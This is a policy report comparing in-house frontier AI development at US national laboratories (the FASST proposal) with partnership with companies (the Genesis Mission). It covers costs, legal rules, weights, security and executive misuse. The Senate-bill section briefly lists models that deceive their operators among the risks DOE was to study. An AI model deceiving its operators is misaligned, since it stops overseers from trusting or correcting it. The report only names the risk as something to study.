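# Should US National Laboratories Build Frontier AI Models or Partner with Private Developers?

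## National laboratories, frontier models and the choices between building and buying

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns or funds 17 national laboratories, whose scientists work on nuclear weapons, energy, materials, particle physics and much else. The laboratories run some of the world's largest scientific computers and hold scientific and nuclear data that no company has. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The laboratories use these models but do not have one of their own.

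People disagree about whether the laboratories should settle for this. Some want them to train frontier models themselves, and in 2024 DOE proposed a public AI programme along those lines, called FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). Others want them to use and adapt what companies make. The Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI in partnership with companies, is closer to this second view. A third, intermediate view is that laboratories and companies should make models together and that the laboratories should keep the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

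On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the order covers exactly the technologies that the law already calls AI and does not change older documents. A DOE "SI supercomputer" is therefore an AI supercomputer. The term does not mean that the machine surpasses human minds, as "superintelligence" usually does when AI companies use it. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

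### The laboratories and the people who run them

The laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They now have 80,000 workers across 13 states, according to Livermore's director, Kimberly Budil, in a discussion summarised in the Council on Competitiveness' *The National Laboratories’ ‘Horizon Scan’*. The Department of Energy puts its scientists, engineers and technical staff at roughly 40,000.

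Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. These three laboratories accounted for half of the roughly $21.3 billion in federal research money that DOE's contractor-run laboratories spent in fiscal year 2024, according to figures Gallo (2026) compiled for the Congressional Research Service in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Much of their work is classified, and researchers cannot send classified code to an ordinary commercial AI service.

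Most people who work at the national laboratories are not government employees. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories are federally funded research and development centres, a legal category for institutions that depend on federal money but are run by contractors. The exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the National Laboratory Directors Council (2021) lists as government-operated. Stanford University runs the SLAC accelerator laboratory, and a partnership of the nonprofit Battelle, the Texas A&M system and the University of California runs Los Alamos. The industrial company Honeywell runs Sandia through a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Facts & Figures* (2026). The laboratories already mix public and private roles, so choosing between "public" and "private" AI means deciding where to draw the line between them.

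The government turned to contractors because federal hiring during the Second World War was too rigid to attract the scientists it wanted. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring still do not apply to contractors, so a laboratory that wanted to recruit people who can train frontier models would start with more freedom than an ordinary agency. It is unclear how much of that freedom survives. Gallo cites a 2013 report by three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the progressive Center for American Progress, which complained that hundreds of DOE site staff double-check decisions that laboratory managers ought to make. Stephen Streiffer, the director of Oak Ridge, made a similar point in the Council on Competitiveness discussion when he asked for the laboratories to move as fast as industry.

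### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose weights determine its output for any given input. Developers begin with web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, which they filter and split into tokens (words or pieces of words).

Pretraining comes next. It is the first stage of training and usually the most computer-intensive. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and the training software compares this with the token that actually follows. If the model gave the correct token probability *p*, its error is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The software adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A model has to learn a good deal of physics and programming to predict the next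 line of a physics derivation or a computer program well.

Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Pretraining takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP by a common rule of thumb, where *N* is the number of weights used for each token and *D* is the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the trained model, called inference, takes about 2 × *N* FLOP per token. One answer therefore takes very little computation compared with training, though the answers to millions of users add up.

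A newly pretrained model only continues text. In post-training, developers make it useful by training it further on good example answers and on scored tasks, where behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. Fine-tuning is later training of the same sort to fit a model to a particular field. Both need far less data than pretraining, but they need problems that experts have chosen and answers that experts can check, which are scarcer. The laboratories have plenty of these, which is one reason a laboratory might sensibly do some stages of the work and leave others to a company.

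### What holding the weights allows

Under hosted access, the user sends requests to a model running on the company's or a cloud provider's computers. The user does not need to buy hardware and can use the newest model on the day of its release. But the company or its cloud provider processes the requests, and the company can change the model, restrict its use or withdraw it.

A laboratory that has a model's weights can run the model on computers with no connection to outside networks. It can also train the model further on restricted data, study its internal workings, and keep one version unchanged for years. However, the laboratory has to supply the computers and staff, and its copy does not improve by itself. The weights also do not come with the training data or the software that produced them, so the laboratory can run and adapt the model but cannot recreate it.

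Reflection AI, a company that aims to release open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), has an obvious interest in the distinction between open and closed models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) presents the case for its approach as "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." This is too strong, since a scientist can check a proof or repeat an experiment whatever model suggested it. The claim is more defensible when a closed model is part of the method, such as when it sorted the data, because other scientists cannot repeat the work once its developer has retired that version.

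### Six options and one old Fortran program

The options form a ladder, from the least control over the model to the most.

| Option | Who holds the weights | Who pays | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe to a hosted model | The company | The laboratory or DOE, unless the company donates access | The company or its cloud provider |
| Run a company's weights on a laboratory machine | The laboratory has a copy | The laboratory, for computers and staff, plus any licence fee | For a proprietary model, the company, under its licence; for an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copy |
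| Fine-tune a company's model | The laboratory, if it has a copy of the original; otherwise the company | The laboratory, for data and further training | The same party as for the original model |
| Make an open-weight model jointly | Anyone, after release | The partners, as they agree | Either partner before release; nobody afterwards |
| Train a scientific domain model | The laboratory | Mostly DOE | DOE |
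| Pretrain a general frontier model | The laboratory | DOE, with money from Congress | The government |

A researcher might inherit an ageing Fortran program that simulates how heat moves through reactor fuel. Its author has retired, the logs of past runs conflict, and the program has to move to a new computer. Arcee AI (2026), a company building a model with DOE, says situations much like this are ordinary in scientific computing.

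With a subscription, the researcher can start today. The Genesis Mission's platform has a Model Access Gateway, where users choose a model and generate a key without waiting for procurement, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The model reads the old code, proposes a translation and writes tests for it. This works only if the code is allowed to leave the laboratory. The price may also be misleadingly low for now. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) lists $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources from the programme's partners, who may later stop contributing.

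If the laboratory runs the weights itself, its code stays on its own systems and the model stays the same from month to month. Argonne already has a service that gives researchers access to AI models on its high-performance computers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026). However, this approach limits researchers to models whose makers publish the weights or will license a copy.

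Fine-tuning would help if the laboratory has hundreds of such programs. Staff could collect old routines, pair them with translations that experts have checked, and train the model on the pairs until it handles the laboratory's coding conventions and libraries. But when a better model appears, staff have to repeat the training on it or decide that the old one is good enough.

A joint project can use the Fortran program as training material. Arcee AI and DOE announced such a project, Genesis-Science-1, in July 2026. They plan to build practice environments from real code, logs, partial results and failures, so that the model learns to carry work through from plan to report. The laboratories are to supply reviewed materials, define the tasks and judge the results, while Arcee AI is to obtain the computers and do both the pretraining and the post-training. The release will include the weights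 and a technical report, according to Argonne National Laboratory. A joint project can thus divide the labour rather unevenly. DOE would have a model that it can keep, but its staff would not have learned how to pretrain the next one.

A scientific domain model is trained on data from one field and does a different job. The laboratory would run the old program thousands of times with different inputs and train a model to predict the resulting temperatures. The model could then replace many slow simulations, but it could not translate the Fortran, and it would depend on the old program for its training data. DOE funds work of this broad kind through the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which is meant to build models using DOE's data and facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. A laboratory can build a domain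 model and also subscribe to a company's model, but success with the domain model is weak evidence that the laboratory could replace the company's.

The last option is to pretrain a general frontier model. The laboratory would have to assemble trillions of tokens, reserve a very large computer for months and carry out all the post-training. Our researcher would use the model much like the subscription, sending a request and getting translated code back, but the public side would own the weights, the data and the training records. Whether that is worth the money depends on how good the model is and whether the laboratories need things that companies cannot or will not supply.

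### Agreements with companies, and a rule against competing with them

An announced partnership may commit the partners to a great deal or almost nothing, depending on its legal form. The weakest form is the memorandum of understanding, a written statement of intent that usually commits neither side to spend money. Hansen's *DOE Taps Reflection AI for Genesis Mission* reports that Reflection AI signed one with DOE in May 2026 to provide an AI layer for all 17 laboratories. Large sums can still accompany a memorandum. According to ExecutiveGov, DOE is putting more than $500 million over five years into cell research connected with a memorandum it signed with the National Institutes of Health and the research organisation Biohub, which is investing $500 million in its own programme.

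A cooperative research and development agreement is a binding contract for shared research. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and the use of its facilities but not money, though the partner may pay the laboratory. The two sides agree in advance who will own any inventions, and for a jointly trained model they would also need to agree who keeps the weights. With a purchase contract, DOE or the laboratory's operator pays for a product or service. The buyer can insist on a fixed model version, notice before the company withdraws it, and limits on what the company does with the laboratory's data.

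A laboratory that trained its own model might be accused of competing with private firms. Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it is "not the Government's intent" that such a centre use its privileged information or facilities "to compete with the private sector". (A 2025 overhaul of the regulation places these rules in a new subpart, 35.4.) A centre may work for customers other than its sponsoring agency when the work is not available from private firms. Gallo reads the restriction as one on competing for federal research contracts, and notes that it does not bind the centre's parent organisation.

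The rules do not forbid a laboratory to train a model for DOE's own use. Selling access to other agencies, in competition with OpenAI or Google, would be much harder to defend. The definition of these centres' purpose is more awkward for advocates of building, because it requires a research need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as effectively. Work with classified weapons data might well qualify, but translating ordinary Fortran hardly does when several companies sell models that do it. The legal argument therefore supports building models for specific tasks that the market serves badly, more than it supports a general wish to own a frontier model.

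The laboratories have faced a similar decision before, over computers. In the early 1950s, when there was little to buy, they built their own. Los Alamos built MANIAC, Argonne built AVIDAC, and Argonne and Oak Ridge built ORACLE together. Within about a decade they had turned to manufacturers, often for machines designed around their needs, such as the Stretch computer that IBM delivered to Los Alamos in 1961. Since then, they have mostly bought their large computers or designed them with vendors.

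Advocates of partnership can fairly cite this history, since the laboratories kept doing first-rate computational science after they stopped building the hardware. But Stretch stood in Los Alamos, where the laboratory's staff decided what ran on it, and IBM could not alter it or switch it off remotely. In that respect, buying a computer was more like holding a model's weights than subscribing to a hosted model.

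## The case for building in-house: the FASST proposal

People who want the national laboratories to build their own AI argue that a government relying on AI for weapons, energy and science should be able to make the technology itself, for purposes it has chosen and under its own control. They rarely claim that a laboratory would make a better general assistant than OpenAI. FASST was the main attempt to turn their argument into a programme. DOE announced it in May 2024, but Congress never passed the bill that would have authorised the money.

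### How FASST took shape

The idea came from the laboratories, whose staff wrote a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security in 2023 and used it to brief Congress. *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023) reports that they wanted to create foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) for scientific and security problems, and admitted that this would take a "moonshot" effort. Rick Stevens of Argonne, one of the report's lead organisers, told senators that the work might be several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project, the $1.8 billion programme behind the first US supercomputers able to perform 10¹⁸ operations a second.

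The Exascale project was about to end, and a DOE advisory committee had warned that the project's staff were anxious about what came next and might leave for private companies. The laboratories therefore had reasons of their own to want a large successor project. This helps explain why so much of FASST concerned supercomputers, though it does not count against the laboratories' arguments.

When deputy energy secretary David Turk announced FASST, he described a model "like ChatGPT for English" that "speaks physics and chemistry", as quoted in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. President Biden requested $455 million in his budget. Technology policy analyst Divyansh Kaushik told Axios that the programme would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

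The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security* (2024) states that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology" and that the laboratories would build "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The roadmap, published in July, had four pillars: data, computing, models and applications. Staff would first convert results from DOE's accelerators, light sources and other facilities into forms that a model can learn from. DOE would also build a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. Researchers would use the data and supercomputers to train foundation models, then adapt the models to particular jobs, such as finding battery materials or managing the electricity grid.

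Six days earlier, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorise the programme, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024). As introduced, it would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The yearly sum was more than five times the president's request and more than double the annual budget of the DOE office that funds supercomputing for open science. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a slide presentation from Brookhaven National Laboratory, lists yearly sums of $700 million, $1 billion, $500 million and $200 million beside the four pillars. The bill also called for at least eight AI centres at the laboratories and 500 new researchers.

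In September the Department of Energy (DOE) asked the public for advice in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). Comments were due by 11 November, but DOE later reopened them until February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest".

### What DOE meant by "build"

DOE promised the most powerful *scientific* AI systems, a much easier goal to achieve than the most powerful AI systems overall. It is less clear whether DOE also meant to train a general frontier model, because its officials and supporters described the goal in different ways.

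Some of the evidence suggests that FASST would build a general model. The Senate bill defined "frontier AI" to include any model with more than a trillion parameters, or weights. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators that the laboratory had worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on software to train a model of that size, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research, Application* (2025). In Hoisie's diagram of FASST, the training data include news, history, law and the humanities as well as scientific papers and computer code. A developer would collect humanities texts for a general language model but would not need them for a model that predicts the properties of alloys.

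Other evidence suggests a narrower aim. Helena Fu, the DOE official in charge of FASST, told Axios that it was less about the general models behind chatbots than about models that have "the language of biology or chemistry or physics". Hoisie lists eleven planned models, ten of which belong to a field or group of fields, such as particle physics, carbon management or advanced manufacturing. The exception, and the closest thing in the plan to a frontier model, is a "Knowledge Integration Model", which would learn from scientific literature and code, generate hypotheses, interact with users and coordinate the other ten.

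The bill's requirements are also weaker than its definitions suggest. Within three years DOE had to develop the concepts and mathematics "needed for frontier AI", which is a duty to do research. It also had to develop "best-in-class" foundation models, but the bill set the minimum size for these at tens of billions of parameters, far below a trillion. DOE could have met both duties without training a general frontier model. Parameter count is a poor test in any case, since a badly trained model with a trillion parameters would pass it. DOE's request for information contained 16 questions for the public, on topics such as data, chips, open release and partnerships. None addressed whether DOE should train a general-purpose model or how large its models should be.

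One respondent, Glenn Lockwood, complained about this confusion. He had left a DOE laboratory to work in the AI infrastructure industry, so he had experience of both sides and a stake in one. Lockwood (2024), in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or*, observed that DOE's experts would talk about trillion-parameter models on one slide and then cite successes with scientific models of a few billion parameters, which a laboratory can train in a couple of hours. The two kinds of model have little in common. Success with small models shows that the laboratories have good data and know their fields, but it is little evidence of whether they could pretrain a rival to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Lockwood's example of a large general model.

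Lockwood advised leaving the very large models to industry, because training them is exceptionally expensive and a large general model usually beats a smaller specialised one. The laboratories could instead use companies' models to generate training data for their own small scientific models, a technique known as distillation. This would make good use of DOE's expertise, but the laboratories would need continued access to the companies' models and permission to train on their output.

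FASST also called for building with outside partners. DOE's roadmap promised the work "in collaboration with academic and industry partners", and the Senate bill directed the energy secretary to seek private partners for all four pillars. This may be why industry liked it. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, all of which sell or design computer hardware, signed a letter of support. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, called FASST one of the government's most significant AI efforts and asked for close collaboration with industry and support for multiple cloud providers. This support suggests that the companies did not expect FASST to compete with them.

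FASST was a plan for large scientific models under public direction, perhaps including one general language model. It never included a detailed plan for matching the leading AI companies.

### What became of the bill and of FASST

The Senate energy committee approved the bill in November 2024 with a new text that kept the programme, the eight centres and the 500 researchers but dropped the $2.4 billion a year. The House science committee approved a smaller bill by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720*. It would have provided $300 million a year, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Even the original Senate bill would only have authorised spending, which Congress would still have had to appropriate separately.

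Hoisie gave the Brookhaven presentation on 23 January 2025, three days after President Trump took office. The slide with the four pillars appears twice, the second time with question marks in place of the dollar figures. The presentation then sketches "FASST 2.0", which puts buying ahead of building, although nothing had yet been built. Its strategy starts with "first class access to leading edge AI models" for DOE scientists, then tests how well commercial models handle DOE's problems.

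Lockwood notes that the Genesis Mission later replaced FASST. Part of FASST's data pillar survived in a 2025 statute. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes plans under that statute for a public-private consortium to curate the laboratories' scientific data.

### Building in order to judge

The arguments for public AI capability do not depend on FASST. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) welcome FASST but find it too small and too reliant on companies. They want the government to own and run data centres, cloud services and models alongside private ones, and to regulate AI companies somewhat as it regulates utilities.

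Proponents of building in-house argue that an agency without its own experts cannot tell a good AI product from a bad one, or a fair price from an inflated one. Years of outsourcing have left the government with too few of these experts. They also expect people who build AI systems to be better at judging them. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, similarly argues in its *Public Comment on Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI* (2024) that the government could validate and monitor companies' models independently if it had its own technical staff.

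Sitaraman and Pascal write of "a more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, objects that no such staff exists in AI. People with these skills can earn far more at a company, and they also care about the workplace and the mission, so a bigger salary budget would not be enough to attract them. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that the difficulty of hiring is a reason to start, since the government will need the expertise anyway. The laboratories are also better placed to hire than most agencies, because their contractors can set pay more freely.

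Judging a frontier model may not require having trained one. The laboratories are expert buyers of supercomputers even though they do not make chips, and NNSA was already testing companies' models for dangerous capabilities when DOE announced FASST. Testers do need to know how training works and where it goes wrong, but they can learn much of this by training mid-sized models and fine-tuning large ones. That need is a good reason to keep a skilled team that trains models regularly, but it does not show that the team's models have to be the best in the world.

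### Work that companies neglect

Companies build what they can sell, and much of DOE's work has few customers. At the Senate hearing, Manchin named advanced manufacturing, nuclear security and genomics as areas without an established commercial market. Fu told Axios that FASST would take on problems that the private sector "won't be investing in or can't invest in". Sitaraman and Pascal compare the billions technology companies have spent choosing which videos and advertisements people see with the much smaller effort to improve veterans' benefits. They add that a public developer would not have to earn a profit for shareholders.

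Lockwood replies that these are all applications. Most of the money in AI goes into data centres and general models, and the government would have to duplicate these before it could start on the neglected problems. The same general model can serve an advertiser and a reactor engineer. DOE may also not save money by avoiding a company's profit margin, since a company spreads the cost of training over all its paying customers, while DOE would bear the whole cost for far fewer researchers.

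But a general model cannot learn from data that its developer is not allowed to see, such as NNSA's data on nuclear weapons. People with the right clearances have to train a model on that data, using a secure machine. They could well do this by fine-tuning a model that a company has already pretrained, so this argument favours FASST's data and applications pillars but gives little support for pretraining in-house.

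### A supply that the state controls

Sitaraman and Pascal also want the government to be independent of its suppliers. A government with a single supplier may have to accept higher prices and worse terms, and the supplier's owner may disagree with its policies. Their example is Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. They also cite the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, when a fault at one security company disrupted customers such as airlines. A public model would give the government an alternative, and companies might offer better terms simply because it existed.

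Lockwood doubts that a major technology company would withhold a critical service from the US government over politics, and sees no precedent for it. A company that did so would suffer for it long after the president had left office. The Starlink case is an imperfect parallel, because the attack was Ukraine's. Still, the lack of a precedent as of 2024 offers little reassurance to a laboratory planning decades ahead. Supply can also fail because the government itself breaks with a company, which the supplier's sound commercial judgment would not prevent.

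A more damaging objection is that a laboratory can guard against losing a hosted model by keeping a copy of some model's weights, whoever trained it. A laboratory that trained its own model would also still need chips. Lockwood points out that almost half of the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue in one quarter came from four customers, each of which bought more than DOE's programmes could. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves describe the market for AI hardware as a near-monopoly. The government could own its model and still depend on chipmakers, though less urgently, because installed chips keep working after a dispute with their maker and a hosted model may not.

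Sitaraman and Pascal also cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed (the federal push for Covid-19 vaccines). These show that the government can drive technology quickly when it wants to. However, contractors built the Apollo spacecraft and drug companies made the vaccines, so those two cases better support the government acting as a demanding customer than building the technology itself.

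### Open science and secret models

Public Knowledge wanted DOE to release the weights of its scientific and energy models so that outside researchers could check and improve them. It accepted security limits such as safety testing and staged release. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, likewise saw FASST as a possible foundation for public AI infrastructure that people outside government could build on. Both positions reflect an attractive principle, that when taxpayers fund a scientific result, other scientists should be able to inspect the model that helped produce it.

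Public ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for openness. Companies already release open-weight models, and Lockwood notes that much of the software for training them is open too. DOE's most distinctive data are secret, and a model trained on them would also have to be secret. FASST's planners recognised this and proposed separate families of models for open science and national security. A public developer could do better than companies by releasing the training data and records along with the weights, which companies seldom do.

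Sitaraman and Pascal argue nearly the opposite about the most dangerous models. They would rather have public employees in a closed, classified facility be the first to encounter any AI system that threatens humanity. Companies are under commercial pressure to release products early, while the government has long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples.

Some people doubt the laboratories' security. At the Senate hearing, John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, cited a report that China had targeted more than 160 Chinese scientists who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021. The committee added rules on screening foreign visitors to the bill. Kaushik told Axios that keeping all classified models at DOE could give adversaries "a single point of attack". A licensed copy of a company's model, fine-tuned on the same secrets, would need the same protection, so the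 concern is where to keep such models and how well to guard them.

### Power in the hands of the executive

If a government owns a frontier model and the computers to run it, no supplier can refuse its requests or enforce terms of use. Advocates of independence regard this as a benefit, but it would also help a president who wanted to spy on opponents or punish them. Such a president needs many analysts, programmers and investigators to cooperate, and some of them will object, resign or talk to the press. A sufficiently capable model could do much of their work, and it would not object or alert the press unless someone had trained it to.

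Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data on citizens in bulk, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They also argue that a public developer is at least democratically accountable, while a company answers to its shareholders. Lockwood finds their picture of a state "free from conflicts of interests" absurd, given how American campaigns raise money and how some people in power behave.

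The accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal expect from political appointees, congressional oversight and the press is also weaker than it looks. The appointees serve the president, who is the person to worry about. Sitaraman and Pascal want to put the most powerful systems in classified facilities, where journalists cannot see them and only some members of Congress and their staff can. Restricting access this way would keep a dangerous model from foreign spies, but it would also hide the model's misuse at home.

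Yet buying a model does not remove the danger. Once an agency has a company's weights on a classified network, the company cannot easily see how the agency uses them, and a company that wants federal contracts may not try hard to find out. Hosted access leaves the supplier more able to refuse, but it gives that power to a few unelected executives. The objection therefore applies to any powerful model under the government's sole control, whoever pretrained it, and the remedy has to be rules about use.

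The Senate bill did little to address misuse of the model by government officials. It told DOE to study a list of AI risks. The committee's version listed nine, including malware, help with nuclear weapons and models that deceive their operators, but not misuse by the government's own officials. The bill relied mainly on an annual report to Congress by the secretary of energy, a member of the president's cabinet, for oversight of the programme as a whole. A revived FASST would at least need to record how officials use the model, prevent them from altering that record, and give inspectors outside the executive branch the clearances to read it.

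## The case for partnering with companies: the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared it with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme and promised that it would "unleash the full power of our National Laboratories, supercomputers, and data resources", according to the American Institute of Physics.

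Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He joined the government in September 2025 after 22 years at IBM, where he headed research. In an El País interview, *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (2026), he called for coalitions of government, companies, philanthropists, universities and allied countries. Genesis begins with models that companies have already made, whereas FASST's planners had hoped that DOE would develop its own AI with help from companies.

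### Why its leaders want companies involved

Gil's main argument is speed. He told the House science committee in December 2025 that the "one single failure mode" he could see was that DOE might not move fast enough, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. He reasoned that AI models already do some work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems, so an adversary who adopted them first would be "1,000x better" rather than 10% better, as Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

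These factors can only apply to parts of a research project. If one step takes a fraction *f* of the project's time and AI makes that step *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. For example, if a simulation takes a tenth of the time and AI makes it a thousand times faster, the project goes only about 1.1 times faster. To double the project's speed, AI has to speed up steps that take at least half of its time, which is a good reason for Genesis to include experiments, data preparation and safety paperwork as well as simulation.

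DOE's record of buying computers strengthens Gil's argument about speed. Lockwood, the former laboratory employee who criticised FASST, notes that DOE asked for bids for its Frontier supercomputer in 2018 and that the machine first appeared in the world rankings in 2022. Microsoft made a similar jump in computing power in less than half the time Oak Ridge needed. Lockwood attributes the difference to priorities, not to an inability to move faster. But a laboratory that spent four years acquiring a computer before training a model would finish far behind the companies, and it could avoid that wait by subscribing to a company's model.

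A second argument is that each side should do what it does best. Companies' models are good at language and code, and Gil wants to extend them to physics, chemistry and engineering with the laboratories' data, which he called "the heart of the equation" at the same hearing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports the mission, agrees. Its *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* credits the laboratories with unique data, instruments and staff, but finds that companies lead in applying AI to science and often have more computers, talent and money. Partnership would let publicly funded scientists learn from the companies and keep up with them.

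Gil also wants to use what investors have already paid for. He described the partnerships as a way to "mobilize the entire capacity of capital, innovation, and scientific and engineering expertise" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The Institute for Progress puts industry's investment in new AI data centres at over $100 billion. DOE's Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, has a total budget of about $8 billion a year.

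Lockwood accepts that DOE should leave the largest models to industry, but he doubts that AI companies need DOE. Unlike Hewlett Packard Enterprise or AMD, which exist to help customers carry out their own plans, OpenAI and Anthropic want to change the world directly, and they are not short of money. The reports and intellectual property negotiations that come with a research contract worth tens of millions of dollars could take their engineers away from more valuable work. Lockwood therefore advises DOE to act sometimes as a helper, and to let outside AI experts judge who gets computer time. He thinks DOE could also offer companies its long experience of keeping public trust in nuclear fission, a dangerous technology.

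Companies have since promised a lot to Genesis, so they evidently expect some benefit, which may be scientific data, future sales or good relations with the government. Their motives matter because a company that joined to win customers may lose interest once it has them or decides it won't get them.

### What the executive order requires

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine supercomputers, cloud services, scientific data, robotic laboratories and AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as running a simulation. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models" for the various sciences. It neither calls for nor rules out a general frontier model of the government's own.

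| Deadline | What the energy secretary has to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify the computers, storage and networks available from government and industry |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
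| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments and manufacturing |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year), then every year | Report to the president on the platform, the partnerships and "measurable scientific advances" |

The yearly report to the president is the order's main test of whether Genesis works, but the order does not require anyone to publish it.

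In February 2026, DOE announced 26 challenges, including fusion energy, the electricity grid, critical minerals, particle accelerators and the production of nuclear weapons. Gil told AIP that a suitable problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as the team adds data and makes it larger. The Institute for Progress objects that the Manhattan Project had only one goal. It wants DOE to pick a handful of challenges and attach figures to them, but admits that this would be politically hard because each laboratory has members of Congress who want it to benefit.

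DOE divides the platform work among teams drawn from the laboratories. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a DOE slide presentation, describes a models consortium, ModCon, that produces reusable software for models, agents and evaluation. A second group, the American Science Cloud, gives researchers a common way to reach data, models and computers at different laboratories. NNSA funds its own teams. Gil told the House committee that a scientist could already pose a question and have the software reserve time on a supercomputer, wait for the results, analyse them and start an experiment.

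### Who builds what

The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, gives the clearest account of how the laboratories and companies divide the work. DOE's agents are "built atop the best frontier reasoning models from U.S. industry". (Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.) The agents are to develop hypotheses, run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production.

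The laboratories tune the companies' reasoning models for DOE and NNSA, and train domain models on their own simulations and experiments. They also keep a catalogue describing each model and agent, so that one laboratory can reuse another's work. They write tests for whether a model is scientifically valid, robust and safe, and whether it makes researchers more productive.

FASST's planners wanted DOE to have its own central "Knowledge Integration Model". Genesis now uses a company's model for this, so it has kept FASST's specialised models but given industry the part closest to a frontier model.

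This division is sensible if DOE can change suppliers. An agent framework that works with several companies' models lets a laboratory replace a model that becomes too expensive or falls behind, and the laboratories' own tests would show which replacement is good enough. The division is less sensible if staff spend years fitting their agents to one company's model. The fact sheet also does not specify who holds the weights of a tuned model, which determines whether a laboratory could keep using it after a dispute. In December 2025 Gil told Congress that some of the platform's models would be open-weight and others classified, and DOE had not yet decided which vendors would take part.

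DOE would still need to build some models if it bought general ones. The Institute for Progress concludes from DOE's descriptions of the challenges that ordinary commercial language models will not be enough and many challenges need purpose-built models. But it points out that industry leads in scientific models too, and advises DOE to ask what each new model would add. Worthwhile additions include open weights, practice for the scientists who train the model, and knowledge that only the laboratories have.

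### What the companies signed

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists developers of frontier models (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD, cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle, and younger firms that apply AI to research, such as Periodic Labs. It also lists XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs technology competitions.

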